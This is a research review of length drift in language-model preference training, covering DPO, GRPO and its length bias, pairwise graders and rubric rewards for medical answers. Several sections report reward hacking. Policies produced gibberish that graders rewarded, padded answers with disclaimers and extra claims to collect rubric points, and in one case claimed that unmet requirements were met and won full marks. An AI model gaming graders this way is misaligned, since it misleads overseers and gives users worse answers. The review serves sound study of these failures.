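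DPO can push a trait far beyond the examples it trains on. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* describes an experiment with a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. In each training pair, the winning answer had three headings and the losing answer had two. After DPO, the model wrote 81.1 headings per answer, whereas supervised training on the same winners reduced the number to 4.4. When the winner and loser both had three, DPO left the number almost unchanged, at 6.1. The model had learned the direction of the difference rather than the number of headings in the winning answers. A consistent difference in length could have the same effect.

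### Restraining the growth

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) describes a successor in which the model also compares its own gradings and trains on the better ones. Because the highest-scoring answer tends to be long, the researchers added a rule for choosing pairs of answers. The winner is the shortest answer scoring within $\rho(S_{\max} - S_{\min})$ of the highest score, where $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest scores for the prompt. The loser is the longest answer within the same distance of the lowest score.

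If scores range from 2.8 to 4.8 and $\rho = 0.4$, for example, every answer scoring at least 4.0 qualifies as a winner, so a concise answer scoring 4.3 would be chosen over a long one scoring 4.8. Setting $\rho$ to zero switches the rule off. The model also preferred longer judgements when it graded gradings, so the researchers discarded pairs in which the winning judgement was too long.

The table shows the results on AlpacaEval, starting from a version of Llama 3 8B that had already learned to follow instructions.

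| | Length in characters | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | 1,943 | 25.10% | 25.47% |
| Round 1 | 1,949 | 27.62% | 27.85% |
| Round 2 | 2,001 | 33.29% | 32.66% |
| Round 3 | 2,064 | 37.24% | 35.45% |
| Round 4 | 2,003 | 39.45% | 39.44% |

The answers grew by only 3 percent over four rounds, while the length-controlled win rate rose by 14 points. Length therefore explains little of this gain, although the test grader, a version of GPT-4, may share other preferences with the model.

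The rule only partly explains the stable length. When the researchers switched it off for the fourth round, the average answer grew by 7 percent, to 2,212 characters, whereas answers from Yuan and colleagues' model had grown by 42 and 64 percent per round. The starting model probably explains much of the difference, since Llama 3 already wrote long answers. Other models do need length control. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), three rounds of DPO without a length penalty produced answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, with meaningless repetition.

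The same researchers also varied the rule in self-rewarding training that left out the step of grading the gradings. Compared with no rule, $\rho = 0.3$ shortened the fourth-round answers from 2,063 to 1,806 characters. The raw win rate fell from 36.1 to 32.0 percent, but the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.7 to 35.8 percent. A developer who looked only at the raw win rate would have rejected the shorter answers.

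### The choice of baseline

A gain also depends on how good the supervised baseline was. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) points out that the baseline is often trained to imitate a weaker model than the one that later supplies the feedback, commonly with GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the grader. The improvement from feedback might then only make up for the weak teacher.

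They tested this with about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. In the feedback pipeline, they fine-tuned a base model on GPT-3.5's answers to a tenth of the prompts, then trained it with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. This raised the raw AlpacaEval win rate by more than 10 points for most base models, compared with fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts did as well or better. When the feedback pipeline also began with GPT-4's answers, the feedback added little or nothing. The results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4.

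Sharma and colleagues used the same model and prompt to produce the training preferences and the test verdicts. A shared bias should have helped the feedback pipeline, which makes its failure to beat the supervised models more striking. However, a model that imitates GPT-4 may also benefit when GPT-4 is the judge, because graders tend to favor their own style. The paper does not report answer lengths, so longer answers from GPT-4 could explain part of the supervised models' success.

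The researchers suggest that feedback achieved little because the baseline rarely wrote answers as good as the teacher's. Training on preferences makes some of the baseline's answers more probable, but it can't reinforce excellent answers that the baseline never writes. In a small simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's answers centered on the 80th percentile of quality and the student's on the 40th. Imitating the teacher gave a higher average reward than optimizing the student's own answers.

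Most of these experiments used DPO. In a smaller test with PPO, feedback improved the Mistral 7B baseline by at most 3.4 points, compared with 14.4 for DPO. The researchers attribute the weak result partly to limited computing power, so it is weak evidence about online reinforcement learning at full scale.

A baseline trained on short answers leaves more room for length to grow, and answers from AlpacaFarm's two supervised models differed in length by 38 percent before any feedback. A weak baseline also makes the gain in quality look larger. A fair test of AI feedback therefore needs a second baseline, trained on the grader's own answers to the same prompts, and should report answer lengths for all the models. If the second baseline's answers are as long and win as often as those of the model trained with feedback, the feedback stage has added nothing measurable.

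Later work supports part of this argument, though it did not repeat the experiment. Pan and colleagues found that DPO consistently produced better results when the winning answers were better, while the quality of the losing answers mattered little. They also showed that when the winning answers stay fixed and the policy generates the losing ones, DPO essentially reduces to supervised training on the winning answers.

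*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* limits the conclusion to cases where a better teacher is available. The paper used pairs of answers from weaker models to train Llama 3.1 8B. Supervised training on the preferred answers lowered the model's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Comparisons can still improve a model when no stronger one exists to imitate, but they can also teach it any consistent difference in length between the preferred and rejected answers.

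## Writing-Zero: creative writing under two kinds of AI grader

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba trained two versions of a language model for creative writing, mostly in Chinese. One learned from a conventional reward model, and the other from a grader that compares two texts and writes a critique before scoring them. The version trained with the conventional reward model wrote answers 45 percent longer than the other's. The researchers present this as evidence that their grader resists length bias, but the two versions also used different update rules, which can affect length on their own.

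### A grader that writes critiques

The paper calls a conventional reward model *scalar* because its output is a single number. The alternative is a *pairwise generative reward model*, which receives a request with two answers and responds in writing. This model identifies the kind of request, draws up criteria for it, and compares the answers on those criteria and on four general ones: following instructions, usefulness, relevance and harmlessness. It then sets weights and gives each answer a score out of 10. The relevance criterion lowers an answer's score to between 6 and 8 if it contains some unnecessary information, so the prompt penalizes one kind of padding even though it doesn't mention length.

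Both the grader and the main policies started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a model trained only to predict text. The team had about 200,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them about writing. They trained a scalar reward model on the whole set and used it to select roughly 10,000 writing pairs in which the winning answer scored high and clearly above the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote example critiques, and the team kept those for 500 pairs on which Claude agreed with the label whichever answer came first. The grader was fine-tuned on these examples, then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for scoring the preferred answer higher.

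The new grader was less accurate than the scalar model. On two in-house sets of writing comparisons, it agreed with the labels 57.5 and 54.8 percent of the time, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 percent. It was trained on much less data, and the team stopped its training early because a filter for uninformative examples was discarding more than 95 percent of the examples.

A pairwise grader needs something to compare each answer with. Comparing 16 answers with one another would take 120 comparisons per prompt. The team's update rule, *bootstrapped relative policy optimization* (BRPO), picks one of the policy's answers at random as a reference and compares the whole group with it. The result sets the answer's *advantage*, the number that determines whether training makes its tokens more or less probable, and by how much:

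$$A_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } S_i > S_{\mathrm{ref}} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $S_i$ is the grader's score for answer $i$ and $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is its score for the reference in the same comparison. The reference is one of the policy's current answers, so the standard rises as the policy improves. BRPO discards prompts where the reference is unusually strong or weak, because nearly every answer would get the same advantage. With 16 answers, it keeps a prompt only if 4 to 12 of them beat the reference.

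The policies with the scalar reward model used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), on which BRPO is based. GRPO also samples a group of answers, but it computes the advantage from their rewards $R_i$:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

GRPO gives a large advantage to an answer that scores far above its group's average, whereas BRPO treats narrow and decisive wins alike. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) criticize BRPO's signal as too coarse and instead rank the answers in a knockout tournament.

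### Length and quality

The table gives the results, with a dash where the paper has no length.

| Model | Average length | Appended explanation | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | – | – | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base, then scalar grader with GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base, then pairwise grader with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised writing model | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |
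| Supervised, then scalar grader with GRPO | – | – | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Supervised, then pairwise grader with BRPO (Writing-R1) | – | – | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The paper gives no units for length. The figures could be Chinese characters or tokens, but the ratios between them hold either way.

The appended explanations address the user and describe how well the model's text meets the request. If the average length includes them, they make up 22 percent of the scalar-trained policy's output, 4 percent of Writing-Zero's and 10 percent of the supervised model's. The scalar-trained policy's output is 580 units longer than Writing-Zero's, and the explanations account for 359 of those units. Without them, its answers are still 18 percent longer than Writing-Zero's.

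The scalar-trained policy scored highest on WritingBench, a public test that uses an AI grader. Jia and colleagues struck out that score as probable reward hacking because they had seen the policy's answers turn into gibberish during training. Writing-Zero was a full point ahead on the in-house test, which used 211 requests and a separate reward model trained on human preferences between answers to those requests. The gibberish also makes the length comparison harder to interpret. If some of the measured answers were unreadable, the average length of 1,872 partly reflects a failed training run rather than a preference for longer prose.

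People compared responses to 166 requests, but only from the policies that started from the supervised model. They rated Writing-R1 better than the supervised model 47 times, worse 13 times and the same 106 times, which is a clear improvement. Against the policy trained with the scalar grader, they rated Writing-R1 better 28 times, worse 18 times and the same 120 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study reports lengths only for the pair of policies that did not start from the supervised model, so neither pair has both human ratings and lengths.

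Three sample requests give some idea of how the second pair differed. Asked for a farewell card to a cat of 15 years, the scalar-trained policy wrote four cards and a list of notes on their design, while Writing-R1 wrote one card and five design notes. The other two requests were for a holiday photo caption and a message to a heartbroken friend. The scalar-trained policy added explanations to both, while Writing-R1 explained only the caption.

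### Whether the grader made the difference

Jia and colleagues tested the scalar grader only with GRPO and the pairwise grader only with BRPO, so the difference of 580 could come from the grader, the update rule or the combination. A run with the scalar grader and BRPO would have helped separate these explanations, and it would have been simple to add by checking whether each answer's score exceeds the reference's.

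Writing-Zero's answers are only 3 percent longer than the supervised model's, but this doesn't show whether pairwise grading caused length drift, because Writing-Zero started from Qwen3-32B-Base, whose average length the paper does not report. If the base model averaged 800, training lengthened both policies' answers considerably, and if it averaged 1,800, pairwise grading shortened Writing-Zero's. The supervised model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the paper doesn't report whether that model's average length includes the reasoning.

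The appended explanations are the best evidence that the grader mattered. Most of the extra length was self-praise, and an update rule that favoured length in general would not obviously favour self-praise over other text. The pairwise grader's instructions, by contrast, penalise unnecessary material.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, isolates the grader's effect more cleanly by replacing only the scalar reward model and keeping the starting model, data and other training settings fixed. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with the scalar model, 69.4 with an AI grader that scored answers one at a time against written criteria, and 71.3 when that grader compared answers in pairs. Over two thirds of the gain from 68.4 to 71.3 came from a single benchmark. The comparison did not measure length, so it supports a claim about quality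 only.

There are also reasons to suspect the update rule. Zhang and colleagues point out that as a policy improves, its answers to a prompt become more alike and their scores bunch together, perhaps between 0.8 and 0.9. GRPO then divides by a very small standard deviation, which magnifies whatever still separates the scores, including a preference for length. Suppose all the answers in a group are equally good and the reward is $bL$, where $L$ is length and $b$ a positive length bias. The advantage becomes

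$$A_i = \frac{bL_i - b\,\mathrm{mean}(L)}{b\,\mathrm{std}(L)} = \frac{L_i - \mathrm{mean}(L)}{\mathrm{std}(L)}$$

The size of the bias cancels out, so a tiny bias affects the policy as much as a large one. BRPO has the same problem, because a longer answer that barely wins also gets +1. But BRPO limits the effect of extremes. An answer three standard deviations longer than average would have an advantage of 3 under GRPO and 1 under BRPO.

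### How GRPO can lengthen answers by itself

GRPO has another feature that affects length, and it operates even when the reward has no length bias. Leaving out a limit on the size of each step, GRPO maximizes

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\rho_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers in the group, $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the old one. Dividing by $n_i$ spreads an answer's advantage over its tokens. If a bad answer has an advantage of −1, each token carries −0.01 in a 100-token answer but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training thus discourages short bad answers more strongly than long ones. Among good answers the effect is reversed, and short ones get the stronger encouragement.

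Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified this bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* while studying DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose answers to mathematics problems became steadily longer during reinforcement learning. They argued that the division by length could have caused some of this growth, which many researchers had taken as a sign of better reasoning.

The division can raise or lower the average length. Suppose a policy writes two correct answers of 550 tokens each and two wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens, so both pairs average 550. The advantages are +1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one. Without the division, training discourages both wrong answers equally, and the average length at first stays about the same. With the division, the weights are about +0.002 for each correct answer, −0.01 for the short wrong one and −0.001 for the long wrong one. Training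 then mainly discourages the short wrong answer, so the average length rises. If the correct answers had 100 and 1,000 tokens and the wrong ones 550, the average would fall.

The correction, *Dr. GRPO* (short for "GRPO done right"), replaces the answer's length with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

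Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both rules while the reward was rising. Once the reward gains slowed, answers kept growing under GRPO, whereas Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On test problems, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter without reducing accuracy. Grader bias toward long text cannot explain the difference, because a program checked only the final answer.

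PPO's formula does not contain this division, but Liu and colleagues found it in all five popular open-source PPO implementations they examined. In experiments that used such code, the update rule may therefore have contributed to the drift along with the reward.

### Objections to the analysis and the correction

Later researchers mostly accept that the bias exists but disagree about its size. *R²PO* (2026) reports that after 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers had grown from 281 to 295 tokens while correct ones stayed at 212. This matches the predicted pattern, but the growth is small and the test had only 100 questions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias matters little in a single GRPO step, because the contributions of good and bad answers roughly balance. It finds a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that applies its limit on changes to each whole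 answer rather than to each token. In *Writer-R1* (2026), Zhao, Zu and colleagues used GSPO to train a writing model with AI-scored rubrics, so the bias may affect creative writing too.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) also criticize the correction in *Balanced Aggregation*. They examined rules that weight every token equally, and they count Dr. GRPO among them. Under such rules, a long answer has more total influence than a short one. If wrong answers are longer, the update mostly discourages those answers, and training can become unstable. Their alternative averages over the tokens of good and bad answers separately, then weights the two averages by the number of answers in each set.

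In their experiments, the better of the two older rules depended on the model. After training on one set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B had a final accuracy of 46.1 percent with GRPO's averaging and 43.5 percent with equal token weights. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had 31.7 percent with GRPO's averaging and 32.9 percent with equal token weights. The new rule did slightly better than both, with 46.4 percent for Qwen3-1.7B and 33.2 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These results are about accuracy and stability, and they do not contradict Liu and colleagues' point about length. According to Liu and colleagues' derivation, maximizing the average reward requires equal token weights, so the extra influence of long answers is not a mathematical error.

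*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but also makes updates more variable. In a small test with a one-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that it improved accuracy by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, gains about as large as the difference between the runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide from November, still recommends Dr. GRPO when answers get longer but not more accurate.

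It is unclear how far any of this applies to Writing-Zero. Jia and colleagues print the GRPO formula with the division by length, but for BRPO they specify only the advantage. They used the verl software library, whose PPO code divided by answer length when Liu and colleagues examined it in 2025, but Huang and colleagues describe equal token weights as verl's default. If Jia and colleagues trained both policies with the same averaging, the averaging can't be the only reason for the gap between them, though it could still have lengthened or shortened the answers of both.

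## Medical answers trained on checklists scored by AI

Training can make answers longer even when they are scored against a rubric, which should leave less room for length bias than scoring by overall impression. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics to train models on medical and science questions, and the answers grew to between 1.6 and 4.1 times their original length. The rubrics mostly listed things an answer should contain, so a model could raise its score by including more.

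### How a checklist becomes a reward

The main policy started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. The growth is therefore measured from a finished chat model, not from a plain supervised baseline. The training data had 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric from a collection called RubricHub. An AI grader read each answer and decided whether each criterion held. GRPO then trained the policy on the reward

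$$R = \frac{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{k:\,w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the grader finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. A negative weight marks something undesirable, and an answer earns those points by avoiding it. In the training data all weights were positive, so prohibitions took the form of statements such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria."

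Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever and the rubric has three items. The answer should explain when to seek urgent care (weight 5), list at least three warning signs (weight 3) and contain no medically incorrect statements (weight 2). A short, accurate answer that covers only urgent care scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Adding a correct list of warning signs raises the score to 1. If the answer lists three correct signs and a false one, it loses the 2 points for accuracy but still scores 0.8, more than the short answer. A second false statement doesn't lower the score further, and a paragraph about choosing a thermometer doesn't affect it.

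Extra text can make an answer meet the first two items but rarely makes it fail them. Only the third item can penalize extra text.

### Longer answers during training

The researchers ran the experiment with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. In the medical run with the strong grader, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, a factor of 2.8. They also tested the trained model on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, which they had not used in training. The average answer there grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters, a factor of 1.7, so the increase in length partly carried over to new questions.

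Standard GRPO can lengthen answers by itself, which may explain some of the growth. But all four runs used the same update rule and settings, and the medical answers grew 4.1 times with the weak grader, so the grader must also have affected length.

### What the rubrics reward

To explain the growth, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 questions. *Presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, made up 90.2 percent of the weight. *Absence-based* criteria, which require an answer to avoid errors or some unwanted content, made up 8.6 percent. The remaining 1.1 percent fit neither group. The table shows how much of each kind the policy satisfied before and after training, and how satisfaction correlated with length.

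| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Satisfied before | Satisfied after | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | +0.374 |
| Lists required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | +0.323 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | +0.113 |
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | +0.421 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | +0.296 |
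| **All presence-based** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% | +0.525 |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | +0.068 |
| Avoids unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.087 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | −0.005 |

The largest improvement was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer. But nearly half the checklist weight was for specific facts, such as how plasma volume changes in pregnancy, and an answer has to state the fact correctly to get the points. So some of the added text was probably useful.

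The correlations come from answers to 500 questions at eight points in training. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted each question's average from its values, so differences between easy and hard questions can't produce a correlation. But length and satisfaction both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. The researchers warn that their analysis does not establish causation, and suggest changing the weights or adding negative criteria as a more direct test.

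Answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria contained more factual claims (a correlation of +0.439) and more incorrect claims (+0.204), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.008). The additional errors thus seem to come from making more claims rather than from making less reliable ones.

HealthBench scores don't always rise with length. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) compared several training methods on that benchmark and found correlations between answer length and rubric score of at most 0.08 in either direction. Answers were also short, averaging 1,157 to 1,700 characters depending on the method. These correlations compare answers to different questions, so they don't contradict Mahmoud and colleagues' finding about changes in answers to the same question.

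### Opposite verdicts with and without the rubric

A panel of three stronger graders (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared the final policy from the strong-grader medical run with the starting model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it didn't. On the 432 questions where both methods produced a majority winner, these figures were 86.3 and 82.2 percent. The trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 of those questions.

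The graders without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The panel's instructions partly explain these results. The panel had to rate conciseness and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Correctness scores depended on the number of errors, so an answer with one or two wrong claims got a 5, and one with three or four got a 3. A longer answer with the same error rate would therefore score lower. This may be sensible for medical advice, because a patient could act on any claim, but it means the lower rating is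 not evidence that individual claims became less reliable.

The researchers checked the panel's judgements of individual criteria against those of medical and science experts, but they did not check its overall preferences this way. No physicians compared the two models' answers.

On HealthBench, the overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 and conciseness by 1.38. A likely reason is that the answers lengthened less. Mahmoud and colleagues link the weaker effects on this benchmark to its more balanced rubrics, in which absence-based criteria have 22.5 percent of the weight. That can't explain these ratings, because the graders didn't see the rubrics and the policy had trained on RubricHub's.

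### Grader errors and missing criteria

A policy can earn undeserved points in two ways. The grader may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important. To measure the first problem, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training grader had newly credited since the previous checkpoint, 25 steps earlier, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

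| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
| New credits rejected by the panel, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |
| Growth in length, medicine | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |
| Growth in length, science | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |
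| Change in overall quality, medicine | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The errors had three main forms, each responsible for about a third of 53,447 cases. The grader gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the answer merely implied, or accepted material only loosely related to the requirement. This leniency makes it easier to earn points by briefly touching on many topics, which may be why answers lengthened more with GPT-4o-mini.

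A better grader reduced both the growth in length and the loss of quality. Even in the best case, the science run with the strong grader, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of comparisons judged without the rubric. Grader errors can't fully explain this pattern, because in the medical run the stronger panel also preferred the trained policy when it had the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore attribute the remaining problem to what the rubrics leave out.

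The researchers trained each configuration only once, so the differences between runs include an unknown amount of chance variation. Medical answers from the model trained with the weak grader may also have been close to the 2,000-token limit. If they started at 2,086 characters and grew to 4.1 times that length, they reached about 8,600 characters, and the limit may have hidden further growth.

### Changing how criteria are combined

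*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) instead blames the weighted sum, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing an important one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions and evaluated it on HealthBench using two scores from an AI grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Coverage* is the score on each conversation's own rubric, and *appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

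Ordinary rubric training raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half, while the answers became almost four times as long. Given only the message "My baby has a fever," the trained policy wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in a long answer.

The researchers found the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, whereas deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about a point, so the drop from deleting the key recommendation was no larger than noise.

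Their solution, *protocol-level rubrics* or ProRubric, groups the criteria into two to five dimensions. A dimension earns points only if the answer complies with every criterion in it:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_{k} W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_{k} W_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in dimension $k$, $W_k$ is their total weight, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 otherwise. In practice, a language model rewrites each dimension's criteria as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names a mistake that voids the whole dimension. The grader then gives one verdict per description.

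In the fever example, the urgent-care and accuracy criteria could form one dimension with weight 7, and the warning signs another with weight 3. The short, accurate answer still scores 0.7. Adding the list with a false warning sign lowers the score to 0.3, whereas under the weighted sum it raised the score to 0.8.

The table compares this method with other changes to the training. Lengths are averages in characters.

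| Training reward | Length | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 3,000 | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 11,700 | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 6,800 | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum with an appropriateness criterion | 10,600 | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 10,400 | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 10,700 | 36.7 | 34.9 |
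| ProRubric | 9,800 | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with an appropriateness criterion | 9,200 | 43.1 | 35.3 |
| Weighted sum, KL coefficient 0.04 | 4,100 | 49.3 | 28.4 |
| ProRubric, KL coefficient 0.01 | 4,900 | 48.0 | 30.5 |

ProRubric improved both scores, but its answers were only 16 percent shorter than those from the weighted sum and still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. The reward still adds up the dimensions, so a policy can gain by including material that completes another dimension.

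Halving the response limit made answers 42 percent shorter but did not restore appropriateness, so the researchers conclude that length did not cause the fall. However, the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the original ones, and the researchers' test does not establish whether appropriateness would recover at the original length.

Their results also support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Appropriateness rose by 8.2 points when the weighted sum included one more criterion, which required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Grouping the original criteria raised it by 8.9 points. Missing criteria and the way criteria are combined both seem to matter, and the largest gain without a KL penalty came from changing both.

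A single rating for the whole checklist did about as well as ProRubric and produced shorter answers than the weighted sum. Any extra length bias in the single rating was apparently smaller here than the incentive to collect points for separate items.

The KL penalty had the largest effect on length, but the effect was not gradual. With the weighted sum, doubling the coefficient from 0.005 to 0.01 only shortened answers from 12,700 to 12,300 characters, whereas the formula for length drift predicts that doubling it halves the growth. Raising it to 0.04 cut answers to 4,100 characters, but the policy also lost most of its gain in coverage. ProRubric with a coefficient of 0.01 kept nearly half of its gain, with answers of 4,900 characters.

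It is unclear whether ProRubric's answers are better than the untrained model's. In blind comparisons of medical answers, made without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answer in about 67 percent of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80 percent. The effect of the weighted sum also depends on the task. On a different set of criteria shared by all tasks, it lowered appropriateness in medicine, science and dialogue but raised it by 16 points in creative writing.

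### Other repairs

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical method used in educational testing. They treat each criterion like an exam question and model the probability that an answer meets it as

$$P(g_j = 1) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $z$ is the answer's overall quality, $b_j$ the criterion's difficulty, and $a_j$ how sharply it separates good answers from poor ones. The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, given a prior centred on zero. Two answers with the same number of points can therefore receive different rewards. The method doesn't remove the incentive to add text, however, because meeting one more criterion always raises the estimated quality if the other verdicts stay the same.

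In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) leave out a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each training step, so the same trick, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, doesn't reliably earn a reward. On science questions, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's late-training score from a stronger grader by up to 7 points. The paper doesn't give answer lengths for these comparisons. Dropout probably does little about an imbalance between presence and absence criteria, because on average it favors the same answers as the full rubric.

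Another approach repairs the rubrics before training. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes poor answers that satisfy every criterion, and another revises the rubric to catch them. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the revised rubric adds a check for this error.

The researchers say that their policies improved by completing tasks properly rather than by writing longer answers. Their AlpacaEval results only partly support this. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training with the repaired rubrics raised the raw win rate from 27.7 to 39.6 percent, but the length-controlled win rate only from 28.9 to 33.6 percent. Correcting for length thus removes about 60 percent of this model's gain, but none of the 3-billion-parameter model's gain.

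A grader can also require evidence for what an answer claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026) studied a policy that had first learned to imitate the answers of a larger model, which had seen the rubrics and been instructed to maximize the score. During reinforcement learning, the policy began to assert that its answers met the requirements without supplying the content. One answer that described itself as at least 7,000 words long received full marks.

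The researchers searched the answers for such claims and regraded those that contained them. This time, the grader had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it credited, and could not accept a claim of correctness alone. The average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Most of the drop came from the grader's new verdicts, while a separate check of the quotations lowered the average by only 0.018.

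A second policy first learned from the token probabilities that a teacher model with access to the rubric assigned to the policy's own answers. Regrading barely changed its score, from 0.894 to 0.889, but the researchers regraded very few of its answers because the search had flagged only 1.7 percent of them, compared with 75.2 percent of the first policy's. When GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every answer in a separate test, the second policy still did better, scoring 0.829 to the first policy's 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.735 to 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter one.

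Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading only for evaluation, so its effect on length during training is unknown. If it were used as a reward, empty claims would earn fewer points, but a policy could still gain points by adding a passage that meets another criterion. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed not to penalize verbose organization.

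## Automated essay scoring in examinations

Automated essay scoring is the marking of student writing by a computer program. People suspected it of rewarding length decades before today's language models existed. A classical system measures features of a text, such as vocabulary range, and combines them in a formula that predicts the marks human examiners would give. Designers have to decide which features to include, and *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's examinations regulator, gives response length as an example of a difficult choice. The examination is not meant to measure length, but including it can bring the program's marks closer to the examiners'.

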